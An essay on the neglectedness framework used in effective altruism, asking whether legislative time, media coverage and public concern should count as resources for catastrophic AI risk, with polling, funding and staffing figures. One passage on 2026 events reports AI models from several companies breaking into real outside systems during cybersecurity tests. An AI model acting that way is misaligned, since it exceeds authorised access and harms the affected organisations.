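# Whether political and public attention counts as a resource for AI risk

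## What does it mean to count attention as a resource?

Donors, and people who want to do good through their careers, have to decide which problems to work on. One common method compares problems by how much is at stake (importance), how easy it is to make progress (tractability), and how few resources already go to the problem (neglectedness). The method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to help others as much as possible per dollar or hour. People who use the method expect an extra dollar to achieve more on a problem that others have largely left alone.

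Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2015 it looked clearly neglected. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, recalls in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that very few people were then thinking deeply about the subject. Since 2023 it has drawn more money and staff, as well as legislators' time, press coverage and public worry. Nobody disputes that the money and staff count as resources, but people disagree about whether the other three, usually grouped together as "attention", do too.

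### The formula

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the method around 2013, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, turned the three headings into quantities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted his version, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to use it. Each factor is a ratio:

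- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the figure a donor or job-seeker wants. The percentage solved cancels between the first and second ratios, and the percentage increase in resources cancels between the second and third.

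Suppose that solving one percentage point of a problem would save 10,000 lives, and that a one per cent increase in resources would solve a tenth of a percentage point. If the world spends $1 billion a year on the problem, a one per cent increase costs $10 million and saves 1,000 lives, or $10,000 a life. If the world spends $10 billion a year and a one per cent increase still solves a tenth of a point, the increase costs $100 million, or $100,000 a life.

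### Why the resources already there matter

Diminishing returns are the reason to expect that proviso to hold. People take the best opportunities first, which leaves poorer ones for those who come later. For example, by the figures in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a donor in the 2000s could have saved a life for roughly $300, at 2025 prices, by paying to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa. Large organisations have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 a life.

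MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put the condition in mathematical form. Let W be the work or money already invested in a problem and X the progress made on it. The progress that one more unit of work brings is dX/dW, which splits into two factors:

dX/dW = (dX/%dW) × (1/W)

Here %dW means a proportional change in W, so the first factor is tractability and 1/W is neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic (X = a log W), every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Tractability is then the constant a, and one more unit achieves a/W, so the return is a tenth as large on a problem with ten times the resources. If returns are linear (X = W), tractability equals W and cancels the 1/W. Every unit of work then achieves as much as the first, so a donor learns nothing from knowing how crowded the problem is. MacAskill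 and colleagues therefore offer a substitute for neglectedness called leverage, which is how much easier progress is at the present margin than on average over the whole problem.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that returns are logarithmic wherever a field contains many separate problems. The argument assumes that the problems range in difficulty from trivial to enormous, with roughly as many at each order of magnitude, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. Solving the problems at each order of magnitude then takes about ten times as much work as at the one before, for about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt names lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one possible case, so the argument can apply to AI policy as well as laboratory science. The pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails where one success outweighs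 all the others, which is how some people see a binding international treaty on AI. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people are working on an issue.

Dividing by W makes sense only if the things counted in W use up opportunities. Counting attention in W is therefore a factual claim that past hearings and articles have used up some of the easy opportunities, leaving fewer for the next dollar to fund.

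The definition of W must also specify which work counts. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem, and includes the helpful side effects of other work under tractability. By that rule, a committee hearing on deepfakes counts as attention to AI but not as effort on catastrophic AI risk.

### "Attention" in the definitions

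Definitions of neglectedness differ on whether attention counts. 80,000 Hours asks how many "people, or dollars" go to a problem, though its scoring table also has a column for active supporters. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* asks whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources", and prefers causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. Berger, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, writes of "less attention from other actors", especially other major philanthropists. One definition on the EA Forum uses the phrase "resources or attention". Giving What We Can's *Choosing a cause* looks for causes that lack "the attention and support" they deserve, which adds a judgement about how much a cause should get.

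In much of this writing, "attention" loosely means money. To illustrate how badly attention can match importance, Coefficient Giving compares research budgets. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times the funding. The comparison doesn't include headlines or parliamentary questions about either disease. This loose usage does little harm for most causes, because fame and funding tend to rise together. It matters more for a subject whose press coverage may have grown much faster or slower than its budgets.

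Karnofsky was more careful at first, writing in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) that a policy area might be crowded because it gets a lot of attention, because interest groups spend heavily on it, or because philanthropists do, and that it might be crowded in one of these respects but empty in another. Yet the same post lists an open "window of opportunity" as a sign of tractability, and a burst of public interest can be such a window. That interest would then make a cause look both more crowded, which counts against it, and more tractable, which counts in its favour. Karnofsky conceded that he and his colleagues had not fully explored how the three criteria relate.

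In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2020) asks what each definition of neglectedness is for. Calling a cause neglected can mean that extra resources would support more promising projects, that the speaker cares about the cause far more than the rest of society does, or that few people or dollars go to it. Oesterheld argues that only the first matters in itself, and that the other two are useful because they are easier to measure and tend to correlate with it.

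Attention can indicate where money and workers are going without being a resource itself. The 80,000 Hours careers guide suggests asking how many people have heard of an issue, and warns that the problems a reader's friends talk about probably already get the most attention. But it treats an estimate of the resources devoted to the problem as the most objective measure. Someone who has the budget figures doesn't need to use attention as a proxy, and should not add it to the total.

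### Four kinds of attention

Counting attention as a resource is difficult partly because the word "attention" covers at least four things, which people measure in different units and which are scarce in different ways.

Legislators' time is the hours that members of a parliament or congress give to a problem in briefings, hearings, drafting and debate. These hours are limited, as are the slots in a committee's calendar. Staff capacity is the time and expertise that legislative and government staff have for the subject. It is closer than the other kinds of attention to the "people" in 80,000 Hours' definition, and a legislature or ministry can increase it by hiring and training. Media coverage consists of articles, broadcasts and videos. Campaigners pay for some of these, but many are produced without their money. Public concern is how worried people say they are in polls. Being worried takes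 no work, and a person can worry about AI, war and the rent at the same time. Active supporters, unlike people who only report concern, contribute time by writing to a representative or giving an evening a week to a campaign.

Concern also differs from salience, which is how high a problem ranks among the things people think about or vote on. A voter might tell a pollster that AI frightens her, then pick a candidate because of grocery prices. She is very concerned about AI, but it has almost no salience to her vote. Many voters seem to be like this. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the AI policy think tank CeSIA, cites a June 2025 YouGov poll in which 43% were concerned about AI causing human extinction. When Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem, about 1% named AI. The pollsters and questions were different, so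 the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide.

Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) reports that 29% of registered voters named the economy, including 15% who named the cost of living, when asked in July 2026 for the one issue that candidates for Congress should discuss. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staffers listed inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% listed AI and data centers.

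The distinction matters in practice, as housing policy shows. In the early 2010s, Berger writes, academics broadly agreed that zoning laws were pushing up rents, but politicians did not prioritise reform because it was not salient to voters. Expert attention achieved little until somebody paid for organisers. Anyone who says that AI risk now "gets attention" therefore needs to say what kind of attention and from whom.

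### Four answers

There are four main answers to how attention should enter the comparison. They can be combined, and staff capacity may need a different answer from public concern.

Attention may be an input that people use to work on a problem, like money or labour. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, an introductory essay on the method, treats it this way when discussing the representation of gay and transgender people in the media. It counts the many people who complain about the subject for free among the reasons extra money would achieve little. If attention is an input, AI risk has become less neglected since 2023 than its budgets and payrolls suggest.

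Attention may instead be an output of money and work. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI says the group reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails, and that it briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Counting both the campaign's budget and the briefings would count the same effort twice, so on this view the figures for money and staff alone show how neglected AI risk is. The view fits less well when attention comes from events or product launches rather than from spending on the cause.

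Others regard attention as a multiplier that changes how much each dollar or year of work achieves. The essay on the method points out that left-wing organisers treat a movement's size as a reason to join it, since numbers bring power, while effective altruists treat size as a reason to go elsewhere. If attention is a multiplier, its growth belongs under tractability. An extra year of work on AI risk could then become more valuable, or less valuable if the attention is harmful, even if AI risk remains as neglected as before.

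The remaining possibility is that attention is zero-sum, so more of it for one problem means equally less for others. A hearing on AI, for example, would take a slot that could have gone to pandemic preparedness. AI risk would become less neglected only because other problems became more neglected. To judge whether the world had gained overall, a donor would have to subtract the losses to those problems from the gains on AI risk.

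## How much attention does AI risk get, and how has that changed since 2023?

Most published figures measure attention to AI as a whole, so they include chatbot reviews and speeches about attracting data centres even when these don't mention risk. Attention to AI's risks is smaller, and covers fraud, bias and lost jobs as well as catastrophe. Attention to catastrophic risk is smaller still. These three have not always moved together since 2022, so a rise in attention to AI is weak evidence of a rise in attention to catastrophic risk.

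### From ChatGPT to the 2026 midterms

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months people who feared an AI catastrophe had a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of several laboratories signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit. Attention to AI and attention to catastrophic risk rose together that year.

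Governments' interest in safety then faded. Whittlestone writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that perhaps the best illustration is a later meeting in the same series, held in Paris in February 2025. The hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests possible causes for the loss of interest, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

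Attention to AI risk cooled unevenly. In June 2025, a report commissioned by California's governor warned of "irreversible harms", including biological and nuclear misuse. In August, after a teenager's suicide that press reports linked to an AI companion, US lawmakers and regulators began to look harder at such products. Their scrutiny concerned a serious risk of AI, but not human extinction.

Whittlestone thought that a stunning new capability or a high-profile failure might bring political interest back. There were several failures in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. The US midterm elections followed on 3 November, and pollsters asked voters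 about AI alongside prices, health care and the war with Iran. The evidence for a revival is mostly these events and polls, because the available counts of legislative and media attention stop earlier.

### Legislators' time

The broadest count of legislative attention is in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), from the previous year's edition of the AI Index. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and the total has grown more than ninefold since 2016. The 2024 total still averages only about 25 mentions a country.

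Mentions of AI are a crude measure of attention to AI risk, because they can include passing remarks and speeches in praise of AI. The published totals are not broken down by subject, so they don't show what share concerned risk of any kind, let alone catastrophe.

Instead of continuing the series, the 2026 edition counts the laws that G20 countries have passed and the witnesses who appeared at AI-related hearings in the US Congress. There were 18 witnesses in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 131 in 2023, and 102 in 2025, the year of the Paris summit. Congress was therefore still hearing more than five times as many witnesses on AI as in 2022 while the US government was losing interest in safety.

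Stanford HAI breaks down hearing witnesses by subject. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 of roughly 420 witnesses testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence. The rest appeared at hearings on finance, research, health, energy and similar subjects. Of the twelve headings, only "user risks, rights and protections" mentions risks, and none mentions catastrophe or loss of control. Testimony about catastrophe is most probably counted under governance or national security, which together account for about 44% of witnesses. But those headings could also include hearings on copyright or military procurement, so the share of witnesses who discussed catastrophe might be anywhere from a few per cent to a large minority. That range is too wide to use in a calculation.

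Neither edition includes data on staff capacity over time. The closest substitute is a list of the AI safety institutes that governments set up to study advanced systems. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and eight more countries and the European Union had promised their own by May 2024. But an institute may have five employees or two hundred, so the number of institutes is a poor guide to the hours and expertise available.

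### Media coverage

Press coverage of AI had been growing since about 2014, and it jumped when ChatGPT appeared. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, among them the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles date from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives tenfold, which doesn't match these figures.)

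At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. Much of the increase in attention therefore came from a product launch rather than from spending by campaigns against AI risk, and much of it wasn't about risk.

To see how the content had changed, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels sentences with "frames", which are stock situations that particular words call to mind. The verb "warn", for instance, triggers a frame called Warning. They picked out frames related to danger and to neighbouring subjects such as crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles containing at least one of these rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards.

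Multiplying those shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the growth in coverage alone would have raised the number to about 317. So about four-fifths of the increase came from more articles about AI, and about a fifth from a larger share of them using such language.

Even so, the Warning frame became up to three times as common relative to other frames. A sentence containing a danger word may not present AI as the danger. It may, for example, describe software that catches fraudsters. Two annotators therefore also read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to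 specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also contributed, rising from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's reading and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these warnings may have been about human extinction, but the percentages don't show how many.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) allows a second, rough estimate. It covers 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described effects of AI and summarise every negative effect. It found negative effects in 12,385 articles, or 40% of the total. This is close to the 45% of articles that contained danger language after ChatGPT's launch in the other study,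 though the two studies measured different things.

The model then sorted each negative effect into one of seven categories of risk, and it agreed well with the researchers' own labels on a test sample of 300. One article could report effects in several categories. Among the American articles that reported harm:

- 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms
- 31.1% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks
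- 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content
- 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems

The last of these categories includes both warnings about loss of control and complaints about ordinary malfunctions. Within it, left-leaning American outlets tended to cover chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones tended to cover the possibility that AI could cause mass harm or extinction. Only Israel, at 21.4%, had a higher share of articles in this category than the United States.

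Of every 100 articles about AI, about 40 report some harm, and about 20% of those, or eight, report a failure or danger in AI systems themselves. Fewer than eight must be about catastrophe, perhaps far fewer, unless many catastrophic stories fall under other headings. A story about a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, for example, would come under malicious use. But Allaham and colleagues, who describe coverage of AI and biological weapons in left-leaning American outlets, found very few such articles there.

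The estimate is rough because it applies an American share to a six-country average and relies on the 17.5% of articles that the researchers could download, which excludes most paywalled journalism. It also treats nearly three years as a single period, so it can't show whether catastrophe took up a larger share of the news after the open letters than before. Both studies end before the Paris summit, so neither can show whether coverage fell in 2025 or rose again in 2026.

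### Public concern

Public concern follows a different pattern, because a large majority of Americans say they worry about the possibility of catastrophe itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September 73% of adults were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A poll that month by AP-NORC, a joint polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the same poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same proportion wanted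 it to protect workers.

Less than a tenth of news coverage of AI is about catastrophe, yet nearly three-quarters of the public say it concerns them. These figures are compatible because news space is limited, so a story on extinction leaves less room for one on deepfakes, while people can worry about both. The survey question also brings up the idea of a threat to human survival, which respondents may not have thought about for months.

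Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the results that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so the 73% figure doesn't show that extinction is the danger people fear most.

It is hard to tell how fast concern has grown. The June 2025 YouGov poll put concern about extinction at 43%, thirty points below Quinnipiac's figure, but differences in wording or in how the pollsters found respondents could explain part of that gap. Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, including majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%). That is a noticeable rise in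 ten months, but far smaller than the sixfold jump in news coverage after ChatGPT. People who want more regulation may be thinking of their jobs or their children, so the trend reflects attention to AI's risks in general.

### Why worried people vote on other things

Far more people are concerned about AI than treat it as a top voting issue. When an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October asked which issues were among the most important to their vote, 35% chose AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the same survey, about four in ten registered voters said new laws on AI should be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want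 the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

AI did far worse when Pew Research Center asked people in July to name, in their own words, the one issue candidates should discuss. Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of registered voters gave, and AI was not on the list.

| What pollsters asked in 2026 | AI | Economy or cost of living | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (September) | 73% | not applicable | Quinnipiac University Poll |
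| A high priority for the next Congress (October) | about 40% | about 80% | Sanders and Catalini |
| Among the most important issues for one's vote (October) | 35% | 85% | EconoTimes |
| The one issue candidates should discuss (July) | under 4% | 29% | Pew Research Center |

Much of the drop comes from how the question is asked. AI gets two-fifths to a half as many mentions as the economy or the cost of living when people may choose as many issues as they like, but less than a seventh as many when they may choose only one. An issue that many people rank fifth will be mentioned often in the first case and very rarely in the second.

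In the April survey of senior congressional staff, where 6% put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues, only 5% put voting rights and protecting democracy there, according to Punchbowl News. Yet *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that in October clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters told Pew that the future of democracy was very important to their vote. A single-digit score in a top-three ranking may therefore mean only that other issues come first, and doesn't prove that voters are indifferent to a subject.

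In the autumn of 2026, several other problems competed with AI risk for American voters' attention. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) cites official figures showing that petrol prices rose 9.1% in September alone and energy prices rose 20.4% in a year. The United States was also at war with Iran. Voters saw these problems in fuel prices and on the news, whereas an AI catastrophe was still a possibility.

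Another reason is that many voters saw no party to reward or punish on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. That was the highest "neither" figure among the twelve policy areas Pew listed, and the next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Voters who fear AI but see no difference between the parties on it have to choose between them on other issues.

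By late September this may have begun to change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, and its analyst, Tim Malloy, described independent voters as siding with the Democrats on the subject. Still, a politician looking at these figures would see that most voters would welcome action on AI but few would vote on it alone.

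None of the rankings measures concern about catastrophic risk separately. AP-NORC asked about artificial intelligence, which respondents could take to mean job losses, children's chatbots or electricity bills. Gallup asked registered voters about the construction of data centres, and EconoTimes reports that 30% called it extremely important to their vote, but that is mostly a local dispute about land and electricity. The polls therefore give only an upper limit on the share of people for whom catastrophic AI risk was a leading issue in the midterms. That share can't have been much above 35% if people could choose many issues, and it was below 4% if they could choose only one.

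## Can attention be added to money and staff in one total?

Nearly three-quarters of American adults say they are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but far fewer vote or campaign on it. To count any of these people as a resource, a donor needs a common unit for people and money. 80,000 Hours provides one in the table it uses to score how neglected a problem is. The table has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and "active supporters", and the best case for treating attention as an input is based on the last of these.

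Sociologists offer some support for adding attention to money and staff. Those who study "resource mobilization", or how social movements gather what they need to act, count many things besides money as resources. EBSCO's *Social Movement Theory* lists public attention among a movement's non-material resources, along with legitimacy, loyalty and personal connections. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argue that how much a group does depends roughly on the resources it controls, and they include volunteers' labour as well as money. If thousands of volunteers already write to their representatives about AI, a donor who pays for more letters will probably achieve less than the first such donor did.

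### The exchange rates

The table runs from 12 for a problem that almost nobody works on down to 0 for one that absorbs $100 billion a year.

| Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $100,000 | up to 1 | up to 1,000 | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 8 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 4 |
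| $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 |

Every two points stand for a factor of ten. A budget of $1 million a year scores the same as 10 staff or 10,000 active supporters, so one staff member counts as $100,000 a year, or 1,000 supporters at $100 each. If a full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year, a supporter could be someone who gives about two hours a year, valued at $50 an hour. This is only one interpretation, because 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it chose these exchange rates.

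80,000 Hours does not add the columns together. When a problem receives several kinds of input, it tells readers to use the column with the lowest score, because most of the resources will be there. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, where the money decides the score. (It gives that score as 4, though by its own table $10 billion scores 2.)

This shortcut loses little accuracy. Even if all three columns held equal resources, adding them would only triple the total, which would lower the score by just under one point. The shortcut also avoids counting salaries twice, as both spending and staff. But with this shortcut, supporters either determine the whole score or don't affect it.

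### How many people are active supporters?

For amounts that fall between the rows, the score is

score = 12 − 2 × log₁₀(annual spending ÷ $100,000)

Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $300 million a year on catastrophic AI risk and that 30 million people count as active supporters. The spending is 3,000 times $100,000, and the logarithm of 3,000 is about 3.5, so money scores about 5.0. At $100 each, the supporters count as $3 billion, which scores about 3.0. This lower score replaces the score for money. If importance and tractability stay the same, the estimated value of an extra dollar falls to a tenth of what it was.

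The result is very different if only the people on a campaign's mailing list qualify. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligent AI, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts its mailing list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They count as $20 million and score about 7.4. Money still has the lowest score, so these supporters change nothing. With spending at $300 million, supporters matter only when there are more than three million of them.

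80,000 Hours never defines "active supporter". The word "active" suggests people who do something, but the column may be meant to include people who merely agree. The bottom row of the table equates a billion active supporters with "everyone", and nobody expects everyone to volunteer for a cause. The possible readings give very different answers. The American figures below assume about 260 million adults.

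| Who counts as an active supporter | Number | Counts as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults concerned about AI as a threat to human survival (73%) | 190 million | $19 billion | 1.4 |
| The illustrative figure | 30 million | $3 billion | 3.0 |
| US adults who name AI as the most important problem (about 1%) | 2.6 million | $260 million | 5.2 |
| People on ControlAI's mailing list | 200,000 | $20 million | 7.4 |

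The highest and lowest scores differ by six points, or a factor of a thousand. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their total scores differ by four points or more, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call. The tenfold cut in the example is worth two points, so it might not change a donor's choice on its own, but the choice between the first and last definitions could.

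### Money and staff today

Actual spending has outgrown the $300 million in the example. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives its figures for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers, whose totals add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The second-largest forecast, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, comes from doubling a half-year figure. But the list leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

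The formula gives $550 million a score of 4.5 and $1.8 billion a score of 3.5, so the growth in grants alone would make AI risk about three times as crowded in 2026 as in 2025. That growth also shrinks the effect of the 30 million supporters. They still count as $3 billion, but with funding at $1.8 billion they cut the value of an extra dollar by 40% instead of 90%. At this level of funding, fewer than 18 million supporters would have no effect.

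The number of staff has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, a total of 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. The count misses researchers, many of them at universities, who don't belong to an organisation that calls its work AI safety. It also overcounts, because it lists Apart Research twice and includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to one of the staff, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

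80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* says 1,100 is probably an undercount and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, about as many as the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs. A staff of 1,100 scores 5.9 and a staff of 3,000 scores 5.0, so money scores lower than staff on either estimate.

The 1,100 staff already include 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials who work full-time on AI risk can be counted as staff, and adding them again under "attention" would count them twice. A congressional aide who spends half a day a week on the subject is probably missing, but a more careful count could include the aide as a tenth of a post.

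Legislators' own time fits the table much less well. ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. If each took an hour of one person's time, 100 briefings would take a twentieth of a working year, or $5,000 at the table's rate. This calculation gives a senator's hour the same value as anyone else's and leaves out the senator's vote. The table has no column for news coverage.

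### Direct and indirect effort

News coverage and hearings on other AI subjects may still help reduce catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours uses the term "indirect effort" for work that contributes to solving a problem even though the people doing it have other aims or are tackling a neighbouring problem. For example, few laboratories study how to prevent ageing, but many biomedical researchers answer related questions or develop methods that ageing researchers can use. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from this indirect work.

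Indirect effort is hard to measure, and the usefulness of each part is even harder to judge, so 80,000 Hours usually accounts for it in the tractability score, which its guide calls solvability. That score depends on how much of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling direct effort, meaning the work of people who set out to solve it. If other people have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling direct effort will solve less.

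A little algebra shows why the correction can work. Let D be direct effort and I the indirect effort, both in dollars, and suppose that returns are logarithmic, so progress is X = a log(D + I). Then:

- neglectedness = 1/D
- tractability = a × D/(D + I)
- neglectedness × tractability = a/(D + I)

The last line is what an assessor would get by counting both kinds of effort under neglectedness from the start. Take $300 million of direct spending and treat the supporters as $3 billion of indirect effort. A one per cent increase in direct spending is $3 million, which is only about 0.09% of the combined $3.3 billion. Tractability is therefore a eleventh of what it would be without the supporters, and so is the value of an extra dollar. (The earlier example gave a tenth because it used only the largest column instead of the sum.)

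An assessor can therefore count supporters in either the tractability score or the supporter column, but not in both. If the assessor has already lowered the tractability score because millions of people are working on AI risk in small ways, entering those people in the supporter column as well would cut the estimate again, to about a hundredth of the original. The tenfold cut in the example is right only if the tractability score describes the effect of doubling everyone's effort, including supporters'.

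Whether the correction can account for public attention depends on what the attention does. Biomedical research is easy to include because it produces the same sort of progress as research on ageing. Some attention to AI is similar. If a newspaper explains to a million readers how people might lose control of AI, it does work that a campaign might otherwise have paid for, and this leaves less for the next donor to fund.

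Other attention may make direct work more productive. A lawmaker who has read about AI in the press may be readier to accept a briefing, so doubling the number of briefings would solve more of the problem than before. No positive value of I can represent this effect, because indirect effort can only lower tractability in the formula. The definition of tractability can cover it, because tractability concerns what extra direct work would achieve in the world as it is. But an assessor would first have to judge whether attention has used up opportunities or created them. 80,000 Hours says that tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, and including public attention makes it harder.

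### Is a supporter worth $100 a year?

The table values every supporter at $100, regardless of what that person contributes. ControlAI's British subscribers provide a rough check on that value. There are about 50,000 of them, so the table counts them as $5 million a year, or 50 full-time staff. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, they have sent over 10,000 emails, which persuaded an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign the campaign's statement.

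If an email takes ten minutes, 10,000 of them take about 1,700 hours, which is less than one person's working year. The table would then overstate the subscribers' work about sixtyfold, unless they did much more than send emails. It took 1,000 to 2,000 emails to win over each parliamentarian. Whether that is a good return depends partly on how much money and staff time the campaign needs to win one over with a briefing instead.

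In defence of the table, money has the same weakness. A $10 million research grant counts as $10 million whether the research succeeds or fails. Oesterheld warns that any total, whether of people or dollars, is difficult to translate into the value of the next project, because returns can diminish at different speeds. Still, the problem is worse for supporters, because nobody has judged whether each name on a mailing list is worth having, whereas a funder who pays a salary has at least decided that the work is worth the money and can stop paying if it isn't.

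### Why supporters can't be spent like money

A philanthropist can move next year's grants from AI safety to malaria, but nobody can redirect 30 million people who fear AI to malaria in the same way. Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, calls people the main intangible resource of a social movement but says they are "not very liquid".

Freeman's examples also show how valuable such a resource can be. The US civil rights movement recruited young people to spend their summers registering Black voters in the South. The work was dangerous, and Freeman doubts that money could have bought it. The volunteers' parents raised funds and drew press attention that paid staff would not have attracted. In the women's movement of the late 1960s, the younger activists had little money but could spread their ideas through underground newspapers and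 left-wing conferences. The National Organization for Women had more money but no such network, and took years longer to reach the same numbers.

Money is not perfectly flexible either. Freeman points out that every resource, including money, comes with constraints on its use. *Movement Meaning of Money* (2024), a study of crowdfunding in Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, reaches a similar conclusion. The movement's donors watched closely how organisers used their gifts.

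AI safety funders have a related difficulty in turning money into skilled work. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on expanding its impact. *Survey of AI safety* reports that attendees at a 2026 summit of people who work on existential risks broadly agreed that talent was the binding constraint on the field, though one critic in the comments thought the organisers had invited people with similar views. If $100,000 reliably bought a year of skilled work, a field with over $1 billion to spend would not be short of people. The exchange rate between money and staff is therefore doubtful too, even without adding supporters to the total.

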